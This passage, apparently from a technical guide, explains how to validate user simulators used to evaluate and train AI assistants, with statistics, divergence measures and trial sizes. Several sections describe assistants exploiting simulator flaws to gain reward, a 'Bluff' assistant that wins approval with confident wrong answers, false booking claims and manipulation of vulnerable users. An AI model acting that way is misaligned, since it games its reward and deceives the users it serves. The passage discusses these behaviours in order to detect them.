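Simulated ratings are weak evidence about a single conversation, but averaging them removes much of the noise. The rank correlation was only 0.37 because people gave seven of the nine writing assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order was mostly chance. The ordinary correlation, which depends on the size of the differences, was 0.93 because both people and simulators gave low ratings to the one assistant that was clearly worse. A simulator can therefore identify a bad assistant more easily than it can rank several good ones.

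A developer should expect weaker results than these for two reasons. First, the best simulators had a profile of the person they were playing, which GPT-4o had extracted from that person's real conversation. With a plain prompt, the correlations in the middle row fell to 0.61 and 0.55. Second, and more importantly, none of the nine assistants had been trained against the simulator, and a score that tracks quality well can stop doing so once training starts to push it up.

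Mehri and colleagues measure something different, whether the whole range of simulated behaviour matches the range of real behaviour. A language model describes how the user acts in each conversation, covering things such as how they make requests and respond to answers. The method converts the descriptions into numbers and sorts them into 500 clusters. It then compares the share of real conversations in each cluster, $P(c)$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q(c)$:

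$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

This number is large when simulators rarely reproduce common human behaviour. If a cluster of users who dispute answers contained 20% of real users but only 2% of simulated ones, it would add $0.2\ln10\approx0.46$ to the total. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a measure that is large when simulators often produce behaviour that is rare or absent among real users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reflects both kinds of mismatch.

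On that combined measure, two groups of real users differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator in coding, scored 0.246 in coding and 0.466 in writing. In coding, it produced too few terse or commanding messages and expressed too much gratitude.

A good score on one such test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. HumanLM-opinion, a simulator trained to imitate people, nearly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding, but it had the lowest overall index of 16 simulators in the main results of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. In that study, GPT-4o came closest to reproducing the assistant's success rates with real users. The average difference on tasks of similar difficulty was 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style matched people's.

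*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends combining a trained classifier, a language-model judge and human evaluation, because no single measure is enough. Even together, these measures don't show which simulator errors a policy could exploit to gain reward.

### Testing a simulator with an unfamiliar assistant

Counterfactual validation, which tests a simulator with an assistant it wasn't fitted to, comes closer to that question.

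A simulator can reproduce the old conversations perfectly and still fail this test. One cause is the bias Tennenholtz and colleagues describe, in which the simulator's labels depend partly on what the old assistant did.

*ConvApparel* contains the data for a practical version of the test. Its 4,146 shopping conversations involve two recommenders, one helpful and one designed to misread requests and search badly. When people rated their own experience, frustration was 0.06 with the good recommender and 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. The researchers then:

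1. fitted simulators only to conversations with the good recommender;
2. had them talk to the bad one;
3. compared the change in their behaviour with the change in people's.

The fine-tuned simulator and one that looked up similar real conversations before each message both expressed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations. Both adapted more realistically than a prompted simulator.

This is encouraging, but the bad recommender's flaws were obvious. Reinforcement learning is more likely to produce a bad assistant that the simulator scores highly. A developer should therefore run the test with versions of the assistant taken from its own training, which means letting some people use them. In the shop example, moving from Ask to Bluff raises simulated acceptance by 6 points but lowers real acceptance by 24. A test with an openly unhelpful assistant might never reveal that the simulator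 gets the direction of this change wrong.

A language-model judge rated frustration and satisfaction in the simulated conversations, so those measurements also need care. On real conversations, its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.17 with what the shoppers reported. Human observers did no better, and they agreed with the judge far more than either agreed with the shoppers, so adding observers to a test doesn't replace asking the user.

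### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose the trained assistant really wins 58% of comparisons with the untrained one. To have an 80% chance of showing that this differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.58\times0.42}}{0.58-0.50}\right)^2\approx 305$$

independent judgements. Halving the advantage to 54% raises this to about 1,220.

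Judgements from the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes long replies will probably like them every time. If each person gives $m$ judgements with correlation $\rho$, the trial needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. With five judgements each and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 670 judgements from 134 people. Suh and colleagues collected at least five judgements per person from at least 90 people for each pair of assistants. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole conversations, which accounts for this correlation.

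A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the assistant is harmless. Zerhoudi uses a rule that would also suit these trials. The developer decides in advance how large a loss is acceptable, say 5 points, then checks the 95% confidence interval. The assistant passes if the whole interval is better than a 5-point loss and fails if the whole interval is worse. If the interval includes a 5-point loss, the result is inconclusive and the trial needs more people.

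### Harm that users don't notice

A harmful assistant can still pass a large preference trial. If real customers accepted most wrong answers, they would probably prefer Bluff to an assistant that asks questions, even though Bluff helps fewer of them. Similarly, the couple in Williams and colleagues' experiment would have rated their imaginary restaurant booking highly.

SimulatorArena shows that people can rate a tutor poorly and still do well with it. Participants gave the maths tutor based on Phi-3 medium an average of 5.67, the second-lowest rating, yet 79% of them reached the right answer, the highest share. The tutor based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 8.20, and 66% of its participants reached the right answer. Only 33 conversations with Phi-3 medium counted and people chose their own problems, so the gap in correct answers could be chance. Even so, a developer could not tell from the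 ratings alone which tutor helped more.

The trial should therefore include a measure suited to each likely harm:

| Possible harm | Measure that would catch it |
|---|---|
| The assistant claims to have made a booking that doesn't exist | Check the booking system |
| It gives confident wrong answers | Have experts check the answers, and ask users what they now believe |
| It solves problems for students who learn nothing | Give a later test without the assistant |
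| Its advice causes trouble later | Follow up after days or weeks and count returns, complaints and repeat requests |
| It manipulates a few vulnerable users | Report results for those users separately, and have experts read the transcripts |

Most of these measures require separate groups, because a person who has solved a problem with one assistant can't start fresh on it with another. Detecting a fall in correct answers from 70% to 60% takes about 356 people in each group. At SimulatorArena's cost of \$5.33 to \$6.50 per human conversation, those 712 conversations would cost about \$3,800 to \$4,600. Detecting a fall as large as Bluff's, from 70% to 40%, would take only about 42 people in each group.

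Rare harms are much harder to find. If a harm occurs in 1% of conversations, there is a 5% chance that it won't appear in any of 300 conversations. If the assistant targets only the 2% of users who are vulnerable, a trial with 300 ordinary participants would include about six of them. Recruiting additional vulnerable participants would expose them to the possible harm, so experts should first review the assistant's conversations with simulated vulnerable users.
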